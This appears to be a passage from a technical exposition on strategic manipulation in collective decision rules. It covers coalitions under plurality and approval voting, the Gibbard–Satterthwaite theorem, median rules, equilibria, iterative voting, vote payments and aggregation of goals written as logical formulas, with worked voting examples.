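Plurality loses this protection once agents accept several goals. The proof relied on every coalition member already voting for c, but an agent that accepts both B and C can vote for only one of them. The five agents who accepted both goals therefore lost to A's four supporters when they split their votes. Uniting behind B may not seem like manipulation, because every agent still votes for a goal it accepts. But all-or-nothing agents never have to lie to gain under plurality, since any plan that benefits every member must make a goal they all accept win, and the best way to do that is to vote for it.

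The approval rule has its own weakness, because agents who are indifferent between the outcomes can help another agent change the result. Li and colleagues give an example with five voters. One accepts only X, two accept both X and Y, and two accept only Y. Y wins by four marks to three. If the two voters who accept both stop marking Y, X wins by three to two. The first voter gains and the other two lose nothing, so the rule is not strongly group-strategyproof.

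The helpers have no reason to take part unless they are paid. If the first voter gives each of them a small part of its gain, all three are strictly better off, and the approval rule no longer meets the weak standard either. When votes can be bought, the number of switches needed is the number of votes to buy. In the nine-agent vote with all-or-nothing preferences, the B supporters could buy the votes of the two C supporters in the same way, although A's supporters might offer more.

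The positive result also requires that agents' preferences be literally all-or-nothing. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) points out that approval voting stops being strategy-proof when agents have finer preferences than approve or disapprove. Suppose A's four supporters in the nine-agent vote mark both A and B, while the others mark only their favourites. B wins with seven marks. If A's supporters all leave B unmarked, A wins with four marks to B's three, and all four gain because they prefer A to B.

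### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite independently in 1975, leaves little hope of finding another rule that neither individuals nor coalitions can manipulate when agents have full rankings. If a rule accepts every possible combination of rankings, returns a single goal and has at least three goals that can win, then either it is a dictatorship or a single agent can manipulate it in some profile.

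The case of two agents and three goals shows why. Suppose the rule is strategy-proof. For a fixed report from agent 1, agent 2's *menu* is the set of goals it can bring about by varying its own report. Agent 2 must always get its favorite goal on the menu, because otherwise it would gain by sending a report that produces that goal. The proof consists of working out which menus are possible.

1. The menu always includes agent 1's reported favourite. Say this is A. Some pair of reports makes A win, so keep agent 2's report from that pair. Agent 1 could get A by sending its own report from the pair. Since the rule is strategy-proof, agent 1 must also get A by truthfully reporting any ranking with A on top. It follows that a goal wins whenever both agents put it first.

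2. Nothing else in agent 1's ranking affects the menu. Suppose two rankings with A on top left different menus, and only the menu left by the first included C. If agent 2 ranks C first and A second, it gets C after the first report and A after the second. An agent 1 whose true ranking is the first would then gain by reporting the second.

3. The menu cannot contain exactly two goals. Suppose agent 1 puts A first and leaves a menu of A and B. By step 2, its true ranking could be A, C, B. If agent 2 ranks the goals C, B, A, it picks B. But if agent 1 had claimed that C was its favourite, both agents would have put C first and C would have won, which agent 1 prefers to B.

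4. The menu cannot have one goal for some favourites of agent 1 and three for others. Suppose reporting A as its favourite leaves only A, while reporting B leaves everything. An agent 1 that ranks the goals B, A, C, and faces an agent 2 whose favourite is C, gets C by telling the truth. It would do better to report A.

So either the menu always contains only agent 1's favourite, which makes agent 1 the dictator, or it always contains all three goals, which makes agent 2 the dictator. An induction on the number of agents completes the proof.

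Plurality fails at the third step because an agent can often bring about only two of the three goals. Suppose the other ballots give A and B one vote each, and ties go to the alphabetically first goal. A third agent can then bring about A or B, but never C. If it prefers C to B and B to A, it has to misreport its favourite and vote for B, because a vote for C would make A win.

A coalition can succeed where its members cannot because its menu can include goals that theirs do not. In the nine-agent vote, each C supporter acting alone has a menu with only A on it. Together, the two C supporters have a menu of A and B, and they prefer B. Each of the three B supporters also has only A when acting alone, but as a group they have A and C.

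Under plurality, manipulation by a coalition is closely related to manipulation by a single agent. If the members of a smallest coalition that can make c win switch to c one after another, w keeps winning until the last member switches. Every coalitional manipulation therefore ends with one that a single agent could carry out in a slightly different profile. However, plurality is vulnerable to coalitions in many more profiles than it is to single agents.

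Requiring a rule to resist coalitions as well as single agents eliminates no further rules, at least when agents may hold any strict ranking. A single agent counts as a coalition of one, so a group strategy-proof rule must also be strategy-proof, and with three or more goals that leaves only dictatorships. Dictatorships also resist coalitions because, as Arribillaga and colleagues note, a coalition that changed the outcome would have to include the dictator, who already has its favourite.

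A manipulation is "obvious" if a coalition can recognise it without knowing how outsiders will vote. Among rules that look only at first choices, as plurality does, only dictatorships prevent all obvious manipulations once there are three or more goals. However, a group can choose a rule that requires a larger coalition. One such rule, which is very nearly a dictatorship, lets a designated agent decide unless all the others agree on a different goal. With nine agents, an obvious manipulation then takes eight of them, compared with five under plurality. Among rules that use the whole ranking, an exception is the Borda rule with exactly four agents and three goals, where no coalition has an obvious manipulation.

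The theorem does not directly cover all-or-nothing agents, but Caragiannis and colleagues use it to show that approval voting is not the only rule that has trouble with indifferent helpers. With three or more goals, no rule based on approval ballots meets the strong standard if it must also choose a goal whenever every agent accepts only that goal.

The proof by Caragiannis and colleagues replaces each agent that ranks the goals with several copies that only accept or reject each goal. An agent that ranks A, B, C becomes two copies, one accepting A and the other accepting A and B. If a false ranking gets the original agent a goal it likes better, the copies can make the corresponding change to their ballots. At least one copy gains and none loses, because a copy that accepted the old goal also accepts any goal ranked above it. An approval rule that met the strong standard would therefore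 yield a strategy-proof rule for rankings. That rule would have to be a dictatorship, which leads to a contradiction.

A coalition can manipulate even a dictatorship. A dictator that accepts several goals may not care which of them wins, so it can change its ballot to please someone else.

### Two goals, and goals on a line

The theorem assumes at least three possible outcomes, so it does not rule out a safe vote between two goals. Plurality is safe in that case because the agents who prefer the losing goal already voted for it and did not outnumber the winner's supporters. But if the group first has to choose which two goals to vote on, agents can manipulate that choice.

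The theorem also assumes that agents may hold any ranking of the goals. Often the goals have a natural order, as dates, budgets or temperatures do, and each agent likes goals less the further they lie on either side of its ideal point, or peak. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. If the number of agents is odd, the group can ask each agent for its peak and choose the median of the reported peaks.

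No coalition can benefit by misreporting to the median rule. Suppose a coalition benefits by moving the outcome to the right. This move makes any agent whose peak is at or to the left of the old median worse off, so every member's peak must be to the right of it. But more than half of the agents have peaks at or to the left of the old median. None of them is in the coalition, so their reports do not change and the median cannot move to the right. The same argument applies to a move to the left.

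The nine-agent profile is single-peaked, with the goals in the order A, B, C. Four peaks are at A, three at B and two at C, so the median peak, the fifth of the nine, is B. Only the supporters of A or C would prefer a different goal, and neither group can move the median toward its own goal by reporting a different peak. Under plurality, however, the same profile selects A, and two agents can overturn that result, so single-peaked preferences do not protect plurality from manipulation.

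In 1980 Hervé Moulin identified all the rules that are strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences, treat agents alike and let every goal win under some profile. Each rule adds n − 1 fixed ballots, at chosen points on the line, to the peaks reported by the n agents and takes the median of them all. Placing half of the fixed ballots at each end gives the ordinary median. Placing them all at the left end gives the leftmost reported peak, which might suit a group that should go only as far as its most cautious member wants. *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) points out that all these rules are also group strategy-proof.

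This security disappears if some agents' preferences aren't single-peaked. For example, an agent might think that half a bridge is worse than either a whole bridge or none. The results of Arribillaga and colleagues imply that, with an odd number of agents, four or more goals and unrestricted rankings, the ordinary median is open to obvious manipulation by coalitions of just over half the group. Plurality is open to obvious manipulation by coalitions of the same size.

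When the number of agents is odd, the median is also the Condorcet winner. More generally, if every profile had a Condorcet winner, the group could always choose it, and no coalition could gain. If a coalition wanted to replace the winner with another goal c, the majority who prefer the winner to c would not join, so c would still lose to the winner. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, find that profiles with a Condorcet winner are essentially the largest collection for which attractive strategy-proof rules exist, even if the rules may use chance.

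A false report can eliminate the Condorcet winner. Suppose three agents rank the goals A, C, B; B, C, A; and C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner. If the first agent instead reports A, B, C, majorities rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The group then needs another way to decide. If it uses alphabetical order, it chooses A, the first agent's favourite.

### When resisting individuals is enough

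The median rule is safe from manipulation by coalitions as well as by individuals. Barberà and colleagues give a condition, called *sequential inclusion*, under which the second kind of safety always implies the first. For any two goals y and z, the condition compares each pair of agents who prefer y to z. The comparison holds from agent i to agent j if j ranks below y every goal that i ranks no higher than z. A profile meets the condition if, for every choice of y and z, the comparison holds in at least one direction for every pair and the comparisons do not form a cycle. If every profile that can arise meets the condition, every strategy-proof rule is also group strategy-proof. This result does not protect plurality, which isn't strategy-proof, and it does not guarantee that an acceptable strategy-proof rule exists.

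The two properties come apart when the joint goal is a bundle of separate decisions. In an example from Barberà and colleagues, a club of three members must decide which of three candidates to admit, and a candidate needs two votes. Each member likes two of the candidates and strongly dislikes the third:

| Member | Votes sincerely for | Dislikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | X and Y | Z |
| 2 | Y and Z | X |
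| 3 | X and Z | Y |

With sincere votes, all three candidates get in, though every member would rather admit nobody. No member can gain by misreporting alone, because voting for candidates they like and against those they dislike is best whatever the others do. But if all three members vote for nobody, the club admits nobody and they all gain.

A member that carried out this plan before the others would be worse off. If member 1 withdraws its votes while the others vote sincerely, X and Y lose and only Z is elected, the one candidate member 1 dislikes. Each member gives up candidates it likes in return for the others giving up the one it dislikes, so they have to act together. Once they have all agreed, no member gains by breaking the agreement alone, because a single vote cannot elect anyone.

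### Drawing one ballot at random

The group could draw one ballot at random and adopt the goal on it, instead of counting the ballots. Under this *random ballot*, an agent's report matters only if the group draws it, and then the agent gets the goal it named. An agent acting alone therefore always does best by naming its favourite.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to the random ballot because the ballots determine only the probability of each goal. In the nine-agent vote, A wins with probability 4/9, B with 3/9 and C with 2/9. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategy-proof scheme for ranked ballots is a lottery over schemes in which either only one agent can affect the result or only two fixed goals can win. The random ballot is a lottery over nine dictatorships, one for each agent.

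Salvador Barberà studied group strategy-proofness for schemes of this kind in 1979. The random ballot lacks this property. Consider one A supporter and one C supporter from the nine-agent vote, who each rank B second and the other's favourite last. Suppose each values its favourite at 1, B at 0.9 and its last choice at 0, and judges a lottery by its average value.

| What the pair names | Chances of A, B, C | Value to the A supporter | Value to the C supporter |
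| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and C (sincere) | 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 | 0.744 | 0.522 |
| B and B | 3/9, 5/9, 1/9 | 0.833 | 0.611 |

Both gain about 0.09 by naming B. Each loses a one-in-nine chance of its favourite, but the other's switch removes a one-in-nine chance of its least favourite. Both gain whenever each values B more than half as much as its favourite. Although the two ballots are insincere, they make the Condorcet winner more likely to be chosen, and the three B supporters gain too.

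But once the C supporter has named B, the A supporter can raise its average value further, from 0.833 to 0.844, by going back to A. The C supporter has the same incentive to go back to C, and if both do this, they lose what they gained by cooperating. Under plurality, the two C supporters who name B have no such incentive, because A wins if either of them goes back to C. The random ballot still allows profitable coalitions, but this one is hard to maintain without a binding agreement.

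## Rival coalitions and stable outcomes

The manipulation test assumes that everyone outside the coalition keeps voting sincerely. If the other agents can respond, a coalition's success may not last. In the nine-agent vote, four agents rank the goals A > B > C, three rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > B > A. The five agents who rank A last can replace it with either B or C, but they disagree about which, so each group wants the other to switch.

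Suppose the B supporters name C instead, which then beats A by 5 to 4. Seven of the nine agents prefer B to C, and they can overturn this result. If the four A supporters and one B supporter name B, B beats C by 5 to 4.

If instead the C supporters switch to B, B has five votes and A has four. The A supporters already vote for A, so they can do nothing more for it. If the C supporters returned to C, A would win again. No coalition can improve on this result for all its members.

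### Nash equilibrium and strong equilibrium

A set of ballots is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can gain by changing only its own ballot. It is a *strong equilibrium* if no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their ballots together. The sincere ballots in the nine-agent vote are a Nash equilibrium but not a strong equilibrium. The ballots that give B five votes and A four meet both definitions.

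Nash equilibrium rules out very few outcomes under plurality. If all nine agents name C, no single agent can stop C from winning, so these ballots are a Nash equilibrium. The same would be true if all nine named a goal that they all ranked last.

Agents in that last case name their worst option, which can never help them. But bad equilibria remain even if nobody does this. *Robust Political Equilibria Under Plurality and Runoff Rule* (Messner and Polborn, 2005) shows this with 11 voters. Six rank the candidates C, A, B, three rank them B, A, C, and two rank them A, B, C. C is the favourite of a majority, and B is the Condorcet loser. Yet if the six C supporters split equally between A and C, B can win with five votes, and no single voter can change that result.

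Messner and Polborn rule out this equilibrium by assuming that each ballot has a small chance of going uncounted. Consider a C supporter who is voting for A. B keeps its lead unless at least two of its ballots go uncounted. If this voter switches to C, then C has four votes and ties with B if just one B ballot goes uncounted, so the voter should switch. If every possible ranking has at least one supporter, only two candidates receive votes in any equilibrium of this kind, and everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer. This is a version of *Duverger's law*, the tendency of plurality elections to become contests between two candidates. The Condorcet loser cannot win such a contest, but the argument does not determine which two candidates will be in it.

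### Strong equilibria and Condorcet winners

Strong equilibrium is much more demanding. Suppose w is winning but more than half of the agents prefer c to w. If those agents all vote for c, it wins however the others vote, and everyone in that majority gains. So a goal can win in a strong equilibrium only if no majority prefers another goal to it.

With an odd number of agents and strict rankings, only a Condorcet winner meets this condition. There is also always a strong equilibrium in which the Condorcet winner wins, namely the one where every agent names it. Any coalition that wants a different goal contains less than half of the agents, so the Condorcet winner keeps a majority of the votes after they leave. (With an even number of agents, exactly half may prefer another goal, and the tie-breaking order can then matter.)

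Sertel and Sanver (2004), in *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, prove this for every rule that treats voters alike and always elects a candidate whom a majority ranks first. Plurality, two-round voting and instant-runoff voting all meet these conditions. With sincere ballots, each of them sometimes fails to elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, but in a strong equilibrium they elect only Condorcet winners.

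The theorem does not cover the Borda rule, because a majority's first choice can lose under it. If five agents rank three goals X, Y, Z and four rank them Y, Z, X, then Y wins with 13 points to X's 10.

In the nine-agent vote, B is the only goal that can win in a strong equilibrium. If there is no Condorcet winner, there may be no strong equilibrium. For example, there is none when agent 1 ranks the goals A, B, C, agent 2 ranks them B, C, A, and agent 3 ranks them C, A, B.

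| Current joint goal | Agents who can overturn it | Goal they name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 and 3 | C |
| C | 1 and 2 | B |
| B | 1 and 3 | A |

Whichever goal is winning, two of the three agents prefer the same alternative, and their two votes are enough to make it win. Changing the tie-breaking order would make no difference.

### Coalitions that would fall apart

A strong equilibrium must withstand every possible coalition, including those whose members would break their agreement at once. *Coalition-proof equilibrium* excludes any coalition plan that some of the members would gain by abandoning. Messner and Polborn combine a version of this idea with the small chance that ballots go uncounted. In their model, voters with the same ranking follow a common leader's recommendation, and the leaders negotiate with one another.

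Their approach can select a winner even in a majority cycle. Suppose the C supporters in the nine-agent vote instead rank the goals C, A, B. Majorities now prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the B supporters name C, C wins by 5 to 4. The A and B supporters, seven agents in all, prefer B to C and could agree to name B. But once the B supporters switched back to B, the A supporters could return to A, which would win with four votes to B's three and C's two. The B supporters rank A last, so they have good reason to refuse the agreement.

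This mistrust protects C but not A or B. If A is winning, the B and C supporters can unite behind C, and neither group would gain by breaking that agreement. B needs votes from A supporters to win, unless C supporters vote for B, their last choice. But the A supporters would rather use their votes to elect A. Messner and Polborn prove that in a three-candidate cycle, the winner is always the candidate who beats the one with the most first choices. Here that candidate is C, which only two agents rank first.

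In the original nine-agent vote, B is the Condorcet winner and is stable, but the same mistrust makes C stable too. According to Messner and Polborn, this happens whenever the candidate with the most first choices is the Condorcet loser, because the supporters of the other two candidates must unite and can do so behind either one. They suggest this may help explain why Britain's Liberal Democrats, often seen as standing between Labour and the Conservatives, seldom win seats even where they would probably beat either party head to head.

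The result depends partly on groups voting as blocks. In one of Messner and Polborn's examples, 40 voters rank the candidates L, M, R, 16 rank them M, L, R, and 44 rank them R, M, L. M is the Condorcet winner, but L wins by 56 to 44 if the M supporters vote for L. The R supporters could offer to help elect M. If all 16 M supporters accepted, the R supporters could betray them and elect R by 44 votes to L's 40. But if only 11 accept, L keeps 45 votes, so the R supporters would gain nothing by betraying them. This makes the offer credible, and M wins by 55 to 45. Messner and Polborn doubt that real electorates can coordinate so precisely.

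This solution might work in a small committee, but the nine-agent vote is too close for it. B can replace C only if C falls to four votes or fewer, and the four A supporters could then return to A and make it win, on the tie-break if necessary.

The chance that some ballots go uncounted can also undermine a Condorcet winner. A strong equilibrium may rely on every agent voting for the Condorcet winner, including those who prefer the runner-up. If a few lost ballots could decide the result, these agents have a reason to vote for the runner-up. Some of Messner and Polborn's examples have a Condorcet winner but no set of ballots that meets both of their conditions.

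### Changing votes one at a time

Sertel and Sanver retell a story from Rowland Hill, who taught at his father's school, where the pupils elected a committee by standing beside the boy they liked best. Boys in the largest groups soon realised that their favourite did not need all of them, and some moved to help another candidate. A few supporters of an unpopular boy decided he had no chance and went to their next choice.

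*Iterative voting* formalizes this process. Agents cast ballots and see the result, and then one agent at a time may change its ballot if this gives a result it prefers. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016) prove in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* that under plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order, the process always ends in a Nash equilibrium, whatever the order in which agents move. The only restriction is that an agent changing its ballot must vote for the goal that then wins, a move they call a "direct reply".

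When an agent switches its vote from a losing goal and makes another goal win, the new winner must overtake the old one, whose score has not changed. The winning score therefore rises, or stays the same while the winner moves up the tie-breaking order, so such moves can happen only a limited number of times. Showing that moves away from the current winner also end takes a longer argument, because they can lower the winning score. If the group breaks ties at random, some sequences of moves may never end, although from any starting point at least one sequence reaches an equilibrium.

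An equilibrium is not necessarily a good result. In the nine-agent vote, the process stops immediately at A because no agent can gain alone. In the three-agent cycle, A wins the sincere vote on an alphabetical tie-break. Agent 2 then switches its vote from B to C, which wins by two votes to one. Agent 1 ranks C last but cannot change the result alone, so the process ends there. If coalitions could change their votes together, the joint goal could keep changing forever.

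Moves by coalitions can also go round in a circle when there is a Condorcet winner. This can happen in the nine-agent vote, even though every agent who changes its ballot gets a result it prefers to the previous one:

| Move | A | B | C | Joint goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All vote sincerely | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| B supporters name C | 4 | 0 | 5 | C |
| A and B supporters name B | 0 | 7 | 2 | B |
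| A supporters return to A | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |

B is less secure with seven votes in the third row than with five in the strong equilibrium, because four of the seven come from A supporters, who can withdraw them and elect A.

In many elections, voters all respond to the same poll at about the same time. Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Trembling toward Duverger*, model this by assuming that each voter allows for a small chance that other ballots will change and votes where their ballot is most likely to matter. The process starts from a sincere poll. If the second-placed candidate is at least four votes ahead of everyone below, then after one round of changes every voter backs whichever of the two leaders they prefer, and nobody wants to change their vote again. With three candidates, a two-vote lead over third place is enough.

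This can help or hurt a Condorcet winner. In the earlier example with 100 agents, sincere votes gave A 40, B 35 and C 25. Fifteen of the C supporters prefer A to B and ten prefer B to A, so the next vote is 55 to 45 for A, the Condorcet winner. In Messner and Polborn's example with L, M and R, however, the Condorcet winner M starts in third place with 16 votes, and M's supporters move to L, which wins.

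The voters may never settle if the first poll is close. Weigel and colleagues construct an election with three candidates and 21 voters in which the vote totals repeat every three rounds and the individual ballots repeat every six. Larger electorates can have longer cycles. But if preferences are random, the chance that the voters fail to settle after one round shrinks as the electorate grows, at least as fast as one over the square root of its size.

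### Negotiation and payments before the vote

Agents may do better if they can make agreements before they vote. *Negotiable Votes* (Grandi, Grossi and Turrini, 2019) begins with an example of three voters and three issues, where each issue needs a majority to pass. Each voter wants one particular issue accepted and does not care about the other two.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
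| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Voter 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No |

With these truthful votes, all three issues fail, so nobody gets what they want. No voter can do better alone, because each already votes for the issue they care about. But if they all voted yes on every issue, they would all get what they want.

In Grandi and colleagues' model, voters can offer one another payments for their votes. They put their own goals ahead of any payment and make deals only about the other issues. For example, voter 1 could pay voter 2 to support issue 1, voter 2 could pay voter 3 to support issue 2, and voter 3 could pay voter 1 to support issue 3. If the payments are equal, they cancel out, and each issue passes with two votes. Grandi and colleagues identify conditions under which these deals remove wasteful equilibria and sustain efficient ones.

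These deals need only small payments because a voter can support a second issue without abandoning the first. But under plurality, an agent has only one vote, so it must stop voting for its own goal to help another. If a group must choose a single joint goal, the payment may also have to compensate agents for losing the goal they wanted.

In *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (January 2026), Kavner proposed payments that depend on the result of the vote. Agents first sign contracts of the form "if X wins, I will pay you this amount", then vote with these payments in mind. The main results concern a consensus rule, under which an option wins only if every agent ranks it first; otherwise, a default option wins.

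In Kavner's example, five agents choose between a new option, here called X, and the default, Y. Agent 5 would gain a lot from X, but three of the others would be worse off.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of Y | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Value of X | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Payment if X wins | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Value of X after payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

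With the payments, X is at least as good as Y for everyone, so all five can vote for it. Kavner proves that under the consensus rule there is always a stable arrangement of votes and payments that leaves no participant worse off than under truthful voting without contracts. Every such arrangement selects an option with the highest total value, and a simple algorithm can find one.

Part of the result extends to plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order. An outcome that does not maximise total value is never stable, because all the agents together could choose a better one and share the gain. But a value-maximising outcome may also be unstable. Suppose the three agents in the majority cycle value their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0. Every goal then has a total value of 3. Whatever payments the agents agree on, some pair will end up with no more than 2 between them.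 Since two votes are enough to win under plurality, that pair can elect the goal that is worth 3 to them together and divide the gain, so no outcome is stable. Under the consensus rule, the third agent could block the change.

Kavner's model also assumes that agents can measure their gains in a common currency, that contracts are enforceable, and that agents outside a coalition vote truthfully once they have taken the payments into account. It further assumes that agents will join any deal that leaves them no worse off, even if others gain far more. Kavner acknowledges that real agents might refuse. If one deal gives two agents 1 and 1,000 while another gives them 2 and 100, the agent offered 1 may hold out for the deal that gives them 2. Agents with unequal bargaining power might also reach results that are less fair, or less efficient, than if they had acted independently.

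### Whether manipulation harms the group

In the nine-agent vote, the C supporters' manipulation replaces the Condorcet loser with the Condorcet winner. A majority prefers the new result, but the rankings alone do not determine whether total welfare has risen. As the earlier utility totals showed, either goal could have the higher total utility under the same ballots.

Some results suggest that manipulation may help more generally. Sertel and Sanver's theorem implies that if every coalition can form and respond, only a Condorcet winner can be a stable outcome under plurality. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) argues that iterative voting improves social welfare. Meir and colleagues also cite simulations in which iterative voting raised welfare or elected the Condorcet winner more often, though most assumed that voters followed particular rules of thumb.

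Manipulation is much harder to defend when only some agents can organise. In the 100-agent vote, six C supporters can elect B by switching to it, although 55 agents prefer A to B. The 15 C supporters who prefer A to B could restore A's win by voting for A, but only if they know about the plan and can respond before voting closes. Otherwise, a small group with better information overrules a majority.

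An organised group can have even more power in the nine-agent vote. If the two C supporters can convince the B supporters that they will never switch, the B supporters must choose between C and their last choice, A. They should vote for C, which then wins even though seven of the nine agents prefer B to C. The B supporters could use the same tactic to elect B, so whichever group commits first gets its favourite. If both groups refuse to switch, A wins.

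Poor information can also prevent useful cooperation. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, models voters who must unite behind one of two challengers to defeat an option they dislike. Each voter has only private evidence about how much support the challengers have. In the unique equilibrium, some voters vote strategically, but they don't fully coordinate. Each voter has less reason to vote strategically when the others do so more.

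Sincere voters can have regrets even when no coalition forms. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie point out that voters may discover after the count that a group of them could have obtained a result they all preferred. Their example is left-wing voters in the 2002 French presidential election, which used a two-round system.

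## Goals written as logical formulas

A joint goal often combines several decisions, as the three friends' holiday did. Each yes/no decision is an *issue*, and m issues give 2^m possible outcomes. Each outcome can be written as a string of m digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the issues are a long holiday, the seaside and the mountains, in that order, 110 is a long seaside holiday without mountains, and 000 is a short holiday at home.

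An agent can state its goal as a logical formula that combines issues using "and", "or" and "not". Each outcome either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so the agent's preferences are all-or-nothing. A short formula can cover many outcomes. With 20 yes-or-no issues, for example, "go to the seaside" is true in 524,288 outcomes.

*Goal-Based Collective Decisions* (Novaro, Grandi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what can go wrong when agents must answer every question instead. A travel-planning program is arranging a city trip. Ann wants to see the church, the museum and the park, Barbara wants only a walk in the park, and Camille wants to visit exactly one place and doesn't mind which. The program requires a yes or no for each place, so Camille picks the museum. Majorities favour the museum and the park, so the plan includes both, and Camille's vote has helped produce a plan that fails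 her goal. If she had picked the park, the group would have gone only there, which would have suited both her and Barbara.

### One rule with three names

The simplest way to extend plurality to such goals is to choose the outcome that satisfies the most agents. Jérôme Lang studied this rule in 2004 under the name "plurality". Novaro and colleagues call it "approval", because each agent in effect approves every outcome that satisfies its goal.

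It is also one of Konieczny and Pino Pérez's merging operators. These operators need a measure of distance between outcomes, and this one uses the crudest, the *drastic distance*, which is 0 if two outcomes are identical and 1 otherwise. The distance from an outcome to a goal is the distance to the nearest outcome that satisfies the goal, so it is 0 for a satisfied agent and 1 for a dissatisfied one. The sum of these distances is the number of dissatisfied agents, and the operator picks the outcomes with the lowest sum.

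If every goal fixes every issue, each agent accepts exactly one outcome. The rule is then ordinary plurality, except that the merging operator has no tie-breaking order and so returns all the tied outcomes, which matters for coalitions. The nine-agent vote fits this form if A is 000, B is 011 and C is 111. With sincere ballots, 000 wins with four votes.

### Support spread over too many outcomes

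Novaro and colleagues object that when issues combine into a huge number of outcomes, each may have only a few supporters. Suppose seven agents vote on five issues, and every goal fixes every issue:

| Number of agents | Goal |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 01111 |
| 1 | 10111 |
| 1 | 11011 |
| 1 | 11101 |
| 1 | 11110 |
| 2 | 00000 |

00000 wins with two votes. Yet on each issue, four of the seven agents want a yes, and five agents could agree on 11111 if each gave way on just one issue. Clones split votes in the same way, but someone has to propose a clone, whereas combining issues automatically produces near-copies of every outcome.

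Looser goals reduce the problem. If the five agents accepted any outcome with at least four yeses, all five would support each of the six such outcomes. But agents with precise goals will often spread their votes across many outcomes, and then a small group whose members want exactly the same outcome can win.

### Voting issue by issue

One alternative is to take a majority vote on each issue. An agent with a loose goal may accept some outcomes where the answer is yes and others where it is no, so the rule has to say how that agent's vote counts. Novaro and colleagues compare three methods:

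- *EMaj* divides each agent's vote equally among the outcomes it accepts. It accepts an issue if the yes votes reach a fixed quota, which is 2 for three agents and 4 for seven.
- *TrueMaj* divides the votes in the same way but compares the yes total with the no total. If they are equal, it leaves the issue open and returns outcomes of both kinds.
- *2sMaj* works in two stages. It replaces each agent's goal with the majority answer to each issue among the outcomes that the agent accepts, and then takes a majority vote among the agents.

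Camille accepts 100, 010 and 001, so EMaj and TrueMaj count her goal as a third of a vote for each place and two thirds of a vote against it. If Barbara's goal is to visit only the park, the park gets 7/3 votes and the other places get 4/3 each. Under all three methods, the group visits only the park. The three methods also select 11111 in the seven-agent vote and 011 in the nine-agent vote, where 011 represents B, the Condorcet winner.

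The methods can disagree, as in these two cases with three agents:

| Outcomes each agent accepts | EMaj | TrueMaj | 2sMaj |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 111; 001; 100, 010 or 101 | 001 | 101 | 101 |
| 000; 111, 110 or 011; 111, 110 or 011 | 010 | 010 | 111 |

In the first case, the first issue has 5/3 votes for and 4/3 against. TrueMaj accepts it because it has a majority, but EMaj does not, because its quota is 2. In the second case, two agents each lean towards yes on the first issue by two to one, and the third is firmly against. The exact totals are 4/3 for and 5/3 against, but 2sMaj rounds each of the first two agents up to a whole yes, so it accepts the issue.

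Novaro and colleagues prove that TrueMaj is the only rule that satisfies all of these conditions:

- It treats all agents alike.
- It treats all issues alike.
- Its result on an issue depends only on how many of each agent's acceptable outcomes contain a yes to that issue and how many a no.
- If all the outcomes that anyone accepts agree on an issue, the result agrees with them.
- Extra support for an answer that is winning or tied makes it the sole winner.
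- Exchanging yes and no in every goal exchanges them in the result.
- Each agent's vote counts equally and divides evenly among the outcomes it accepts.

The last condition lets us replace an agent who accepts three outcomes with three smaller voters who accept one each. Every issue then becomes a yes/no vote, and an argument like the one for May's theorem completes the proof. EMaj violates the condition about exchanging yes and no because its quota favours rejection. 2sMaj violates the last condition because it rounds.

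All three methods still have a serious weakness, because they can choose an outcome that satisfies nobody. If three agents have the goals 111, 010 and 001, majorities reject the first issue and accept the other two, so all three methods choose 011. Novaro and colleagues reply that this matters less if the aim is a compromise, and 011 does differ from each goal on only one issue. But that defence works only if agents care how close the outcome is to their goal. If they care only whether their goal is met exactly, choosing any of the three original goals would make one agent better off and nobody worse off. Choosing an outcome that satisfies the most agents always avoids this defect.

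### Gaining by asking for less

The holiday example shows how an agent can manipulate a merging operator. Marie accepts 000, 001 and 111, Alain accepts 001 and 110, and Pierre accepts 000 and 110. The operator described earlier uses the *Hamming distance*, the number of issues on which two outcomes differ, and returns 000, 001 and 110. The friends might therefore end up with 110, which Marie does not accept. Everaere and colleagues show that she can prevent this by leaving 111 out of her stated goal.

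| Outcome | Total distance, Marie truthful | Total distance, Marie omits 111 | Supporters, Marie truthful | Supporters, Marie omits 111 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The other four outcomes have a total distance of at least 3 and no supporters. When Marie accepted 111, 110 was only one change from an outcome she accepted, since the two differ only about the mountains. Once she drops 111, the nearest outcome she reports as acceptable is two changes away from 110. The operator then returns only 000 and 001, both of which she likes. The same lie does not help her under simple counting, because it only removes a supporter from an outcome that was already losing.

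Whether Marie gained depends on how we measure satisfaction with a set of outcomes. Everaere and colleagues use three main measures: whether at least one chosen outcome meets the agent's goal, whether all of them do, and what share of them do. Marie was already satisfied by the "at least one" measure, so her lie gained her nothing there. It raises her satisfaction from 0 to 1 by the "all" measure and from 2/3 to 1 by the "share" measure.

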